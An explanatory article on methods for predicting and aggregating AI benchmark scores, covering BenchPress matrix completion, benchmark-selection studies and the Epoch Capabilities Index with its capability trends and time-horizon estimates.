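The second contest has a column mean of −0.5, a standard deviation of 1.2 and the coordinates (0.5, 0.5). The predicted x is 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 1.06. The logit is −0.5 + 1.2 × 1.06 = 0.77, which corresponds to a score of 68%. Without the correction, the prediction would be 61%. The correction raises it because the model did better in mathematics than in coding, and the contest resembles the mathematics benchmark.

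If the model had only one known score, a would equal that score and the correction would be zero. BenchPress would then predict that the model is the same number of standard deviations above average on every benchmark.

The offset is an average of standardised scores, so it depends on which other models took the same benchmarks. This makes it too low for a strong new model with results only on hard, recent benchmarks. If all the model's known scores are equally close to the average, the correction is zero and the offset stays too low.

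### How many factors there are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the table as effectively rank 2, meaning that two numbers per model largely determine its scores. BenchPress itself describes each model by three numbers, the model offset a and the correction's u₁ and u₂. Its matrix rank is also higher than 2. The correction has rank 2 within a single run, the model offset adds a third factor, and adding the column means back in step 4 adds a fourth on the logit scale.

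The first argument for two factors comes from predicting hidden scores with another method, Soft-Impute, which has no offsets. Soft-Impute fills the gaps with rough values, approximates the full table with r factors, replaces the gap values with the approximation's values, and repeats the last two steps. The error on hidden scores was lowest at r = 2, whether the scores were raw percentages or logits, and rose with more factors.

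Closely related models, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, could have influenced this result, because a method can predict one model's scores by nearly copying the other's. As a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took the 17 newest models out of the table and used the older models and two thirds of each new model's scores to predict the rest of its scores. Two factors were still best with logits, but one, two and three factors did about equally well with raw percentages.

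The best number of factors also depends on the method. When tuned, non-negative matrix factorisation did best with one factor under every transformation of the scores, and probabilistic matrix factorisation did best with three or five. Both were less accurate than BenchPress. For BenchPress's correction, they used two factors, based on the Soft-Impute test, and did not try other numbers, although the offset may already capture much of what the first factor would.

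The second argument uses parts of the table that have no gaps. A singular value decomposition splits a complete table into factors, ordered by how much of the variation between models each explains.

| Benchmarks | Models | Explained by one factor | Explained by two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

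These tables are small. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so the two largest factors would explain at least 40% of the variation regardless of the scores. The models with complete results are also the popular ones, which may be more alike than the rest.

Larger tables need more factors. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, counted how many it takes to explain 90% of the variation in three other tables. It took two for the 57 subjects of MMLU across 5,452 models, six for 56 tasks for text-embedding models, and eight for 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards, the table most similar to BenchPress's.

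The two results are compatible. A third or fourth factor can reflect real differences between models but be too weak to estimate from 31 scores per model, in which case including it makes predictions worse. These data can therefore support only about two factors, though models may well have more abilities than that.

### What the factors measure

To interpret the factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the whole table and decomposed the result. All 133 benchmarks have loadings (weights) of the same sign on the first factor. The loadings range from 0.042 to 0.097, and each would be 0.087 if all were equal, so no single group of benchmarks dominates. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score highest on this factor, and small or old models score lowest. Ranking models by this factor gives nearly the same order as ranking them by mean standardised score, with a Spearman correlation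 (the correlation between two sets of ranks) of 0.893. The first factor is therefore a measure of general capability, like the one that earlier factor analyses found.

More than three quarters of the cells in the completed table are predictions, so part of this pattern could come from the method that filled them. But the first factor correlated positively with the published scores alone for 131 of the 133 benchmarks, so the general factor is not just a product of the filling.

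The second factor mostly separates tests of coding and long documents from tests of competition mathematics and web research. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is higher on it than GPT-5.5. The label "domain" is only approximate. The five benchmarks at the coding end include the Artificial Analysis index, which covers many domains. The factor may also partly reflect a benchmark's age, since the coding end has older tests such as MBPP+ and the other end includes two mathematics contests held in 2026.

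### Accuracy on hidden scores

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's scores, predicted them from the rest of the table and repeated this with different random splits. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points. They also tested other methods on the same hidden scores.

| Method | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| Mean of the benchmark | 10.0 |
| Mean of the benchmark, adjusted for the model's mean standardised score | 8.2 |
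| Soft-Impute with two factors | 5.1 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, shown five similar models, names hidden | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5, shown five similar models, names visible | 3.5 |

The second row uses raw percentages, while the first, third and fourth use logits. Using logits lowers BenchPress's median percentage error only slightly, from 8.25% to 7.77%.

Knowing a model's general level reduces the error by about 2 points, and BenchPress reduces it by nearly 4 more. A second ability does not account for all of that further gain, because a single factor, unlike a plain mean, allows some benchmarks to respond more strongly to general ability than others. When each score was replaced by its rank within the benchmark, the median percentage error was 11.6% for the model mean, 9.8% for a method with one factor and 8.4% for Soft-Impute with two factors. More than half of the improvement thus came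 with the first factor, although the one-factor and two-factor methods also differ in other ways.

GPT-5.5's result with visible names probably depends on what it had learned about the models, including some of the hidden scores. Without the names, it did about as well as BenchPress but needed a paid query for each batch of predictions. A method based on observational scaling laws, which summarise each model by its results on a fixed set of benchmarks, had an error of 5.9 points, partly because few models had all the results it needed.

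BenchPress also beat the simplest baseline, predicting each benchmark's median, on two tables built from other collections. On HELM's data, its error was 2.9 points and the baseline's was 4.1, a reduction of about 30%. On Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of evaluation results, the errors were 2.9 and 7.0, a reduction of almost 60%.

In all these tests, researchers can only hide scores that someone has published. Developers choose which benchmarks to report and may leave out poor results. If they do, the unpublished scores tend to be lower than the hidden ones, and predictions for them would be too high.

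### Choosing a few benchmarks to run

To find which benchmarks someone with a limited budget should run, Zeng and Papailiopoulos built sets step by step, each time adding the benchmark that most reduced the error over the whole table. The first five they added were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles. With these five scores known, the median error was 3.93 points. When they considered only cheap benchmarks, they got GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the coding test Aider Polyglot and two mathematics tests, with an error of 4.55. They also checked all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks. The best set had an error of 4.47, so the step-by-step search came close to the best possible result.

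These errors are lower than a new user should expect, for two reasons. First, the search chose the five benchmarks using the same table used to measure the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point this out and advise repeating the search for other data. Second, the scores on those five benchmarks count as predictions with zero error, and they can make up as much as 16% of all scores. At 16%, the reported median is only about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

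#### Newly released models

The most realistic test covers 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only the 23 to 59 models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's own scores, chosen at random. The median prediction error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The improvement from five to ten known scores probably comes mostly from counting the known scores, which again have an error of zero. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the table. When ten are known, ten of its 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the eleven real errors, 0.5 points. The seven models with at most 25 scores have errors between 0.5 and 1.8 points, while the three with more than 60 have errors of 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7. Those three are more informative because known scores are a small share of their totals. Their errors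 were 5.3, 4.7 and 7.0 with five known scores, so the extra five did help, but much less than the medians suggest.

#### Keeping models in order

For many users, the order of the models matters more than their exact scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one score hidden, and checked whether the predictions put the two models in the right order.

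| Smallest true gap between the two models | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Any | 83.8% |
| 1 point | 86.3% |
| 2 points | 88.0% |
| 5 points | 92.1% |

About three quarters of the pairs have a gap of at least five points. For the closer pairs, the accuracy is roughly 56%, not much better than chance, though this is only an estimate because the percentages are medians over benchmarks. The 92.1% also has no simple baseline to compare it with. If strong models tend to score higher on all benchmarks, ordering each pair by average score would also be right in many cases.

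### When to trust a prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible causes of large errors, and eight had a clear effect under both of their error measures. Benchmarks are harder to predict if their scores are widely spread, if few models have taken them, or if no other benchmark correlates strongly with them. Models are harder to predict if they are weak, do not reason at length before answering, have few known scores or have no close match in the table. Predictions for new models also get worse if the table contains only much older ones.

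Benchmarks with similar patterns of scores are more useful for predicting a missing score than benchmarks on the same subject. Removing all other benchmarks in the same category had no significant effect on the error, while removing the strongly correlated ones did. But such correlations are often calculated from very few models. GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web research, have a correlation of 0.99 across only five models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this does not mean one benchmark measures what the other does. All five are leading models, and whichever is strongest overall tends to score highest on both.

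A small neural network, trained to predict the size of BenchPress's error, estimates how reliable each prediction is. It uses how much BenchPress's prediction differs from those of similar methods and how well the data support the prediction, for example how many scores the table contains for that model and that benchmark.

| Predictions kept | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| Most trusted 20% | 1.83 |
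| Most trusted 40% | 2.51 |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.10 |
| All | 4.6 |

The estimates therefore do separate good predictions from bad ones, though some of the trusted predictions may be of little use. If all models score between 88% and 92% on a benchmark, any prediction in that range is accurate but doesn't show which model is better.

BenchPress also turns the expected error into an interval. It uses other hidden scores to find the multiple of the expected error that covers 90% of the actual errors. If that multiple were 3, a prediction of 70% with an expected error of 4 points would have an interval from 58% to 82%. BenchPress's actual 90% intervals were about 27 points wide, and its 80% intervals about 20. These widths make the predictions look less accurate than the median error does, because they reflect the size of large misses and the median doesn't.

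Intervals shrink as more models take a benchmark. In a separate test on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the 80% interval was 32 points wide when five models had known scores and 23 points wide when 20 did. Predictions are therefore least certain for new benchmarks, where they would save the most work.

### Other methods on the same data

Smola also studied which benchmarks to run, using eleven tables of scores. One was an earlier version of BenchPress's table, with 83 models, 49 benchmarks and 33.8% of the cells filled. The method selects whole benchmarks, rather than questions within one benchmark as Bowyer and colleagues do. It then predicts the other scores by linear regression, with coefficients based on the correlations between benchmarks. For example, if a model has taken only one benchmark and scored 1.5 standard deviations above average, its predicted score on a second benchmark that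 has a correlation of 0.8 with the first is about 1.2 standard deviations above average.

The selection rule that Smola recommends is called facility location, after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It looks for the set with the highest

sum over all benchmarks of (correlation with the closest benchmark in the set),

counting negative correlations as zero. Suppose benchmarks A and B have a correlation of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.4. Choosing A alone gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.4, more than B (2.3) or C (1.9). Adding B would then raise the sum by only 0.1, because A already represents it well, while adding C raises it by 0.5. So the rule picks A and C. Older rules from information theory can instead pick a benchmark because the chosen ones predict it badly. Such a benchmark is unusual, but it may tell nothing about any other.

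To measure accuracy, Smola set some models aside, selected benchmarks using the others and calculated

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared distances from the benchmark means).

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than the benchmark means.

| Table | Cells filled | R², five benchmarks by facility location | R², five random benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
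| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 77% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 31% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| BenchPress, earlier version | 34% | 0.05 | 0.12 |

On the BenchPress data, no rule was significantly better than choosing at random, and the predictions were hardly better than the benchmark means. Smola attributes this to the correlations, which were estimated from too few shared scores. Another rule maximises the R² expected if the estimated correlations were exact. On the BenchPress data, the expected R² was 0.76 but the actual R² was −0.09. On MMLU, both were 0.92.

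This seems to contradict Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who found that a well-chosen set clearly beats a random one. But they chose and tested their set on the same scores, while Smola tested on separate models. The gap between 0.76 and −0.09 shows how much testing on the same scores can overstate how good a selection is when data are sparse. Other differences also lower Smola's result. R² uses squared errors, so a few large misses can sharply reduce it without affecting a median. The older table is smaller, and most models had results on only some of the chosen benchmarks. The advantage of running those five benchmarks is therefore unproven for new models, though knowing a handful of scores clearly helps.

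A more flexible method did better on the same table. In October, *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presented MatrixFormer, a neural network with 78 million parameters. It was trained to fill gaps in more than a million artificial tables. Some had only a few factors and others had many, and the gaps followed different patterns. The network treats every cell as a separate input and alternately combines information along rows and along columns. It fills a new table in one pass without further training.

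Saha and colleagues tested it against Smola's regression on four of Smola's tables. They selected up to 15 benchmarks for each new model and measured error as the square root of the average squared error, in standard deviations.

| Table | MatrixFormer | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.608 | 0.717 |
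| BenchPress, earlier version | 0.907 | 1.179 |

On the BenchPress data, the regression again did about as well as the benchmark means, while MatrixFormer's error was 23% lower. The table therefore contains usable structure, but a method can miss it if it has to estimate every correlation from a few shared scores. On the full MMLU table, where the correlations can be estimated from thousands of models, the regression did slightly better than MatrixFormer. Saha and colleagues did not compare MatrixFormer with the BenchPress method, so it is unclear which predicts published scores better.

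### Predictable scores and necessary tests

A median error of nearly five points is small enough to tell whether a model will score around 40% or around 70% on a benchmark, which can help a developer decide which of many training runs deserve a full evaluation. It is too large for comparing the best models, because it could hide the 4-point gaps between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. Published scores also vary with the test set-up, and BenchPress predicts these published scores, which may differ from the results of a controlled test.

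Zeng and Papailiopoulos stress that a benchmark can still be worth running when other scores predict its results. Running it can show which questions a model fails, how it handles new kinds of data, and whether it may have seen the test material before. For example, a model trained on leaked answers would score well above its prediction, but people would notice only if they ran the benchmark. Benchmarks also influence what developers work on. If everyone ran the same five, developers could tune their models to them, and the correlations that make the other scores predictable would weaken. Smola sees a similar risk and recommends running the full set of benchmarks occasionally.

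## The Epoch Capabilities Index: models and benchmarks on one difficulty scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two ratings. BenchPress, by contrast, predicts the missing scores in a table but leaves users to decide how to average the scores into a single number per model. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, described the ECI method in December 2025. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but the index is Epoch AI's own product and combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

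### From capability to expected score

If C is the capability of a model, D the difficulty of a benchmark and α the benchmark's slope,

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

In logits, this is

logit(expected score) = α(C − D),

which is the Rasch model with a slope added and a whole benchmark in the place of a single question. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve because they expect scores to rise roughly in line with capability over the range a benchmark covers, and to flatten where the benchmark is too hard or too easy. Past scores have usually followed such curves with larger and newer models.

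A benchmark's slope reflects how much its items differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, and the slope is steep. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale.

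| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain 2 × ln(4)/α points, which is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength better, but over a shorter range. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 5 percentage points in a measured score shifts the implied capability by about 2.5 points on WeirdML and 1 point on ARC-AGI.

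Any benchmark is less informative about a model's ability when the score is near the bottom or top of its range. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified calculation for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, in which a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

### Solving the two-model example

The formula can resolve the comparison between models A and B from the first section. A had the higher average, 82.5% to 55%, but B did better on the medium benchmark, the only one they shared.

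The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so one has to fix both before solving for the capabilities. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so the expected scores, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged.

Let the medium benchmark have a difficulty of 0, which fixes the zero point, and let all three slopes be 1. The rest follows from the four scores:

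1. A scored 70% on the medium benchmark, so its capability is logit(0.70) = 0.85.
2. B scored 80% on it, so its capability is logit(0.80) = 1.39.
3. A's score of 95% has a logit of 2.94, so the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0.85 − 2.94 = −2.10 (with unrounded values).
4. B's score of 30% has a logit of −0.85, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23.

These values also predict the two missing scores. On the hard benchmark, A has a logit of 0.85 − 2.23 = −1.39, which corresponds to a score of 20%. On the easy one, B has a logit of 1.39 + 2.10 = 3.48, which corresponds to 97%.

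| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.85) | 95% | 70% | 20% (predicted) | 62% |
| Model B (1.39) | 97% (predicted) | 80% | 30% | 69% |

B now ranks first. The order depends entirely on the medium benchmark, since only that benchmark links the two models. If a faulty test run had given B a score of 65% on it, A would have ranked above B.

The prediction also depends on the assumed slopes. With a slope of 2, the hard benchmark would have a difficulty of 1.81, and A's predicted score on it would fall from 20% to 13%. Four scores are too few to determine the slopes in addition to the capabilities and difficulties, so a real fit needs many more overlaps.

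Setting A to 130 and B to 150 puts the example on a scale like Epoch AI's. Each original unit then becomes 37 points, the hard benchmark moves to 181, and each slope shrinks from 1 to 0.027, so the predicted scores stay the same.

### The original fit

Ho and colleagues applied the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, including developers, who may publish only their best results. If a model had scores from several test settings, the researchers used the highest.

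The fit has one unknown for each model and two for each benchmark. To remove the two indeterminacies, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, which leaves 253 unknowns, or about one for every five scores. An algorithm then looks for the values that minimise

the sum of (actual score − expected score)² over all known cells + a penalty on large values.

This takes a few seconds on a computer. Using another benchmark as the anchor hardly changed the results.

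GPT-4 received a capability score of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. These scores are hard to interpret by themselves, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them with a familiar gap. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them.

The fitted formula reproduces most scores reasonably well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions differ by model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test with images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A single number cannot represent such differences, which is why *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates four abilities instead. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also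 warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field.

#### Weights that nobody chose

The fit gives every score in the table equal weight, so a score on MMLU, which has roughly 16,000 questions, counts as much as a score on a benchmark with 50. ONEBench instead counts every question, so large benchmarks dominate. Ho and colleagues used scores on whole benchmarks because results on single questions are often unavailable, and requiring them would have ruled out many benchmarks.

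One drawback they point out is that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both doubles its weight, even though no answer has changed. Adding three similar mathematics tests likewise gives mathematics more weight in the index.

To see how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some at random and re-estimated the pace of progress. Across 100 selections, the median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The full set gave 0.55. The overall pace therefore does not depend on any particular benchmark, although all the selections came from the same collection, which probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

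Another test compared capability estimates from two groups of benchmarks: those for which leading developers had published results, and those for which none had. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they publicize, the first group should give higher estimates. Its estimates were higher by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of a similar size, so this is not clear evidence of tuning.

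### The Bayesian version of 2026

The original method gave one best value for each model. In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced it with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the change was made to better justify the estimates of uncertainty and to allow direct comparisons between models.

The curve is the same, but the treatment of errors is new. Least squares counts a miss of 5 points equally at an expected score of 50% and at one of 97%. The new version assumes that actual scores scatter around the expected score μ according to a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. The standard deviation is

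2σ × √(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ is the benchmark's own noise level. With σ at 0.1, scores typically deviate by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, by 6 points around 90% and by 2 points around 99%. The fit estimates σ separately for each benchmark, so a noisy benchmark has less influence on the capabilities.

Epoch AI starts from very broad assumptions about capabilities and difficulties and uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. A sampling algorithm generates thousands of complete sets of capabilities and difficulties that are compatible with the scores. A model's published ECI is its average capability over these sets, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of its values.

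The share of sets in which one model is ahead of another gives the probability that it is more capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The Artificial Analysis index had put Opus one point ahead of Astra at its October launch, and a probability of 72% still leaves a substantial chance that Opus is more capable.

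#### What the anchors do to the intervals

Each set of values starts on an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI stretches and shifts so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two models therefore have no interval, even though their benchmark results are no more exact than those of other models. Their uncertainty is instead included in the other models' intervals, which describe positions relative to these two.

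The effect grows with distance from the anchors. If the true gap between the anchors were 10% smaller than the estimated one, stretching it to 20 points would enlarge every distance by a ninth. A model at 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5, would move up by 2.7 points, while a model at 151 would move up by only 0.1.

#### Scores close to 100%

A beta distribution cannot handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of limit can affect capability estimates. The logit of 99.9% is 6.9, and that of 99% is 4.6. If capability were estimated only from a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, this difference would correspond to 11 points. Tim H noticed the problem soon after the change, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026).

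The new noise formula gives more influence to scores near 0% or 100%. If noise were constant along the curve, a score of 95% would determine capability about 5.3 times less precisely than a score of 50%, which matches the figures in *A benchmark is a sensor*. Under Epoch AI's formula, it is only 2.3 times less precise. This is reasonable if scores scatter less near the top. But a benchmark with wrong answers in its key may have a practical maximum of 95%, and the missing 5 points would count as evidence about the model.

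Epoch AI limits this problem by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after correcting for guessing. It also keeps those models' scores outside that range. Bogaart and colleagues report that switching to the Bayesian fit moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

### Benchmarks that are still too hard

A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate if no model does well on it. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.65 on the original scale and scores 1% (a logit of −4.6). The estimated difficulty then depends on the benchmark's slope, which is unknown.

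| Slope | Estimated difficulty | Expected score of a model at 2.25 | Years until the best models score 50%, at 0.55 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.25 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| 2 | 4.95 | 0.5% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 3.80 | 0.2% | 2.1 |

The data cannot distinguish between these cases. In all of them, a weaker model is expected to score less than 1% (third column), and a benchmark of 100 questions is too small to tell 0.7% from 0.2%. Yet the forecasts in the last column differ by a factor of four.

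Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because scores near zero put hardly any upper limit on difficulty. Such scores do set a lower limit, since models would have answered more questions correctly on an easier benchmark. The estimates improve once some models score 20% or 30%, because the rise shows how steeply scores increase with ability.

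Until then, the problem affects difficulty estimates much more than capability estimates. Whether a benchmark has a difficulty of 5 or 7, a failing model's expected score is close to zero, so failing barely affects the model's capability estimate. The first model to do well on such a benchmark is harder to place, because the fit can match its unexpectedly high score only by raising the model's capability, lowering the benchmark's difficulty, or both. The model's first ECI may therefore change as other models are tested on the same benchmark.

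### The latest scores, and why old ones move

Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record ECI of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The earlier scores in the table come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, so they use the old method.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
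| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The intervals of the last two models overlap almost completely, so Fable 5's record in June was not a clear lead. Scores for small early models are much more uncertain. Cerebras-GPT-13B, from March 2023, has an ECI of 82 with an interval from 68 to 91. The interval is wide partly because the model is so far below both anchors.

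A model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. Suppose a third model, C, joins the two-model example with 90% on the easy benchmark and 75% on the medium one. Judging by A's scores, the easy benchmark is 2.10 units easier than the medium one, but judging by C's, it is only 1.10 units easier. A least-squares fit on the logits gives a difference of 1.60. The easy benchmark is therefore harder than A's scores alone suggested, so A's 95% on it counts for more, and A's capability rises from 0.85 to 1.10. B stays at 1.39, so the gap between A and B shrinks by almost half.

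The same happens in real data. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023, GPT-5 fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62, narrowing the gap between them by 6%. On the current scale, an earlier Epoch AI table gave GPT-5 nano at high effort an ECI of 138.8. By September 2026, GPT-5 nano had a score of 141.1, although a different treatment of effort settings may explain part of the change. Anyone comparing two models should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index, and anyone quoting a score should give its date.

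The anchors may also change, as Epoch AI's current documentation leaves open whether to revise them. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort, but the current documentation names GPT-5 without an effort setting.

### Measuring the pace of progress

Because old and new models are on one scale, researchers can plot a trend over a longer period than any single benchmark remained useful. Epoch AI keeps saturated tests such as GSM8K and HellaSwag in the index for this purpose.

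Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at that pace. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 0.84 units on the original scale and 20 points on the current one. One original unit therefore equals roughly 24 points, and the trend was about 13 points a year.

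Progress has since been faster. The record rose by 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At the original rate, it would have risen by about 16 or 17.

#### Time horizons

To give the scale a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues linked it to the time horizons of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people typically need for them. The tasks mostly involve software. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and tested it on the others, with an R² of 0.85:

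time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

For GPT-4 this gives about 4 minutes, and for GPT-5 about 3 hours. A time horizon doubles whenever capability rises by ln(2)/3.69, or 0.19 units. The implied doubling time is therefore

ln(2)/(3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or 4.1 months.

Ho and colleagues write "around 5 months" in their main text, but a footnote with the same calculation arrives at about 4.

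The index predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. The median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. An R² of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it seems, because capability and time horizons both rose steadily over these years, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will correlate. A stricter test would check whether a model that is unusually strong for its release date on one measure is also unusually strong on the other.

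Extending both lines gives a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

#### Better algorithms or more computing power

Models improve because developers use more computing power for training and because they use it better. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues assume that

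C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the number of calculations in training and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing small and large models from the same family, which share a training recipe. The average over three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, so ten times as much computing power adds about 0.39 units.

Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. By this estimate, better algorithms account for a little over half of the yearly gain of 0.55.

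The factor of 6 is very uncertain because k is in the exponent's denominator. The first two Llama generations give factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1, with a lower k, gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also looked directly for later models that reached the same capability with less computing power. By this measure, the computing power needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median around 10. The method also assumes that a new algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. If some innovations help only at large scale, no single factor describes the progress.

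#### Detecting an acceleration

If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, capability should start to rise faster. Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could detect this. They simulated models and benchmarks, doubling the pace of improvement at some date, and fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities of the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before. With moderate noise, the method detected the change two to three months after it happened.

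The method also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations in which progress was steady. On real data, it estimated that the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold for detecting an acceleration, and even a ratio above it would have been weak evidence with so many false alarms.

Later data are stronger evidence that progress sped up. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting models that reason at length before answering and to those that do not. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year from September 2024, and the others by 6 points a year from 2023. The reasoning models' line also started nearly 5 points above the other one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

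The September trend line predicted a record score of about 168 on 9 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval reaching up to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that interval, about five months earlier than the trend line predicted. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but that Fable's score is a single data point.

### Indexes for single fields and for internal use

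Epoch AI also calculates indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two use subsets of the general index's benchmarks, while the third adds many cybersecurity tests that the general index leaves out. A model gets an index score for a field only if its results are between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks. All three indexes use the same scale as the general index, so a model's scores can be compared with each other. According to Epoch AI, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160.

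Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* used the cybersecurity index to check claims about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that drew attention in April 2026 for its hacking abilities. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The article also explains why some people saw little difference between the two models: Mythos Preview had two versions, and the one from April was much stronger than an earlier internal one.

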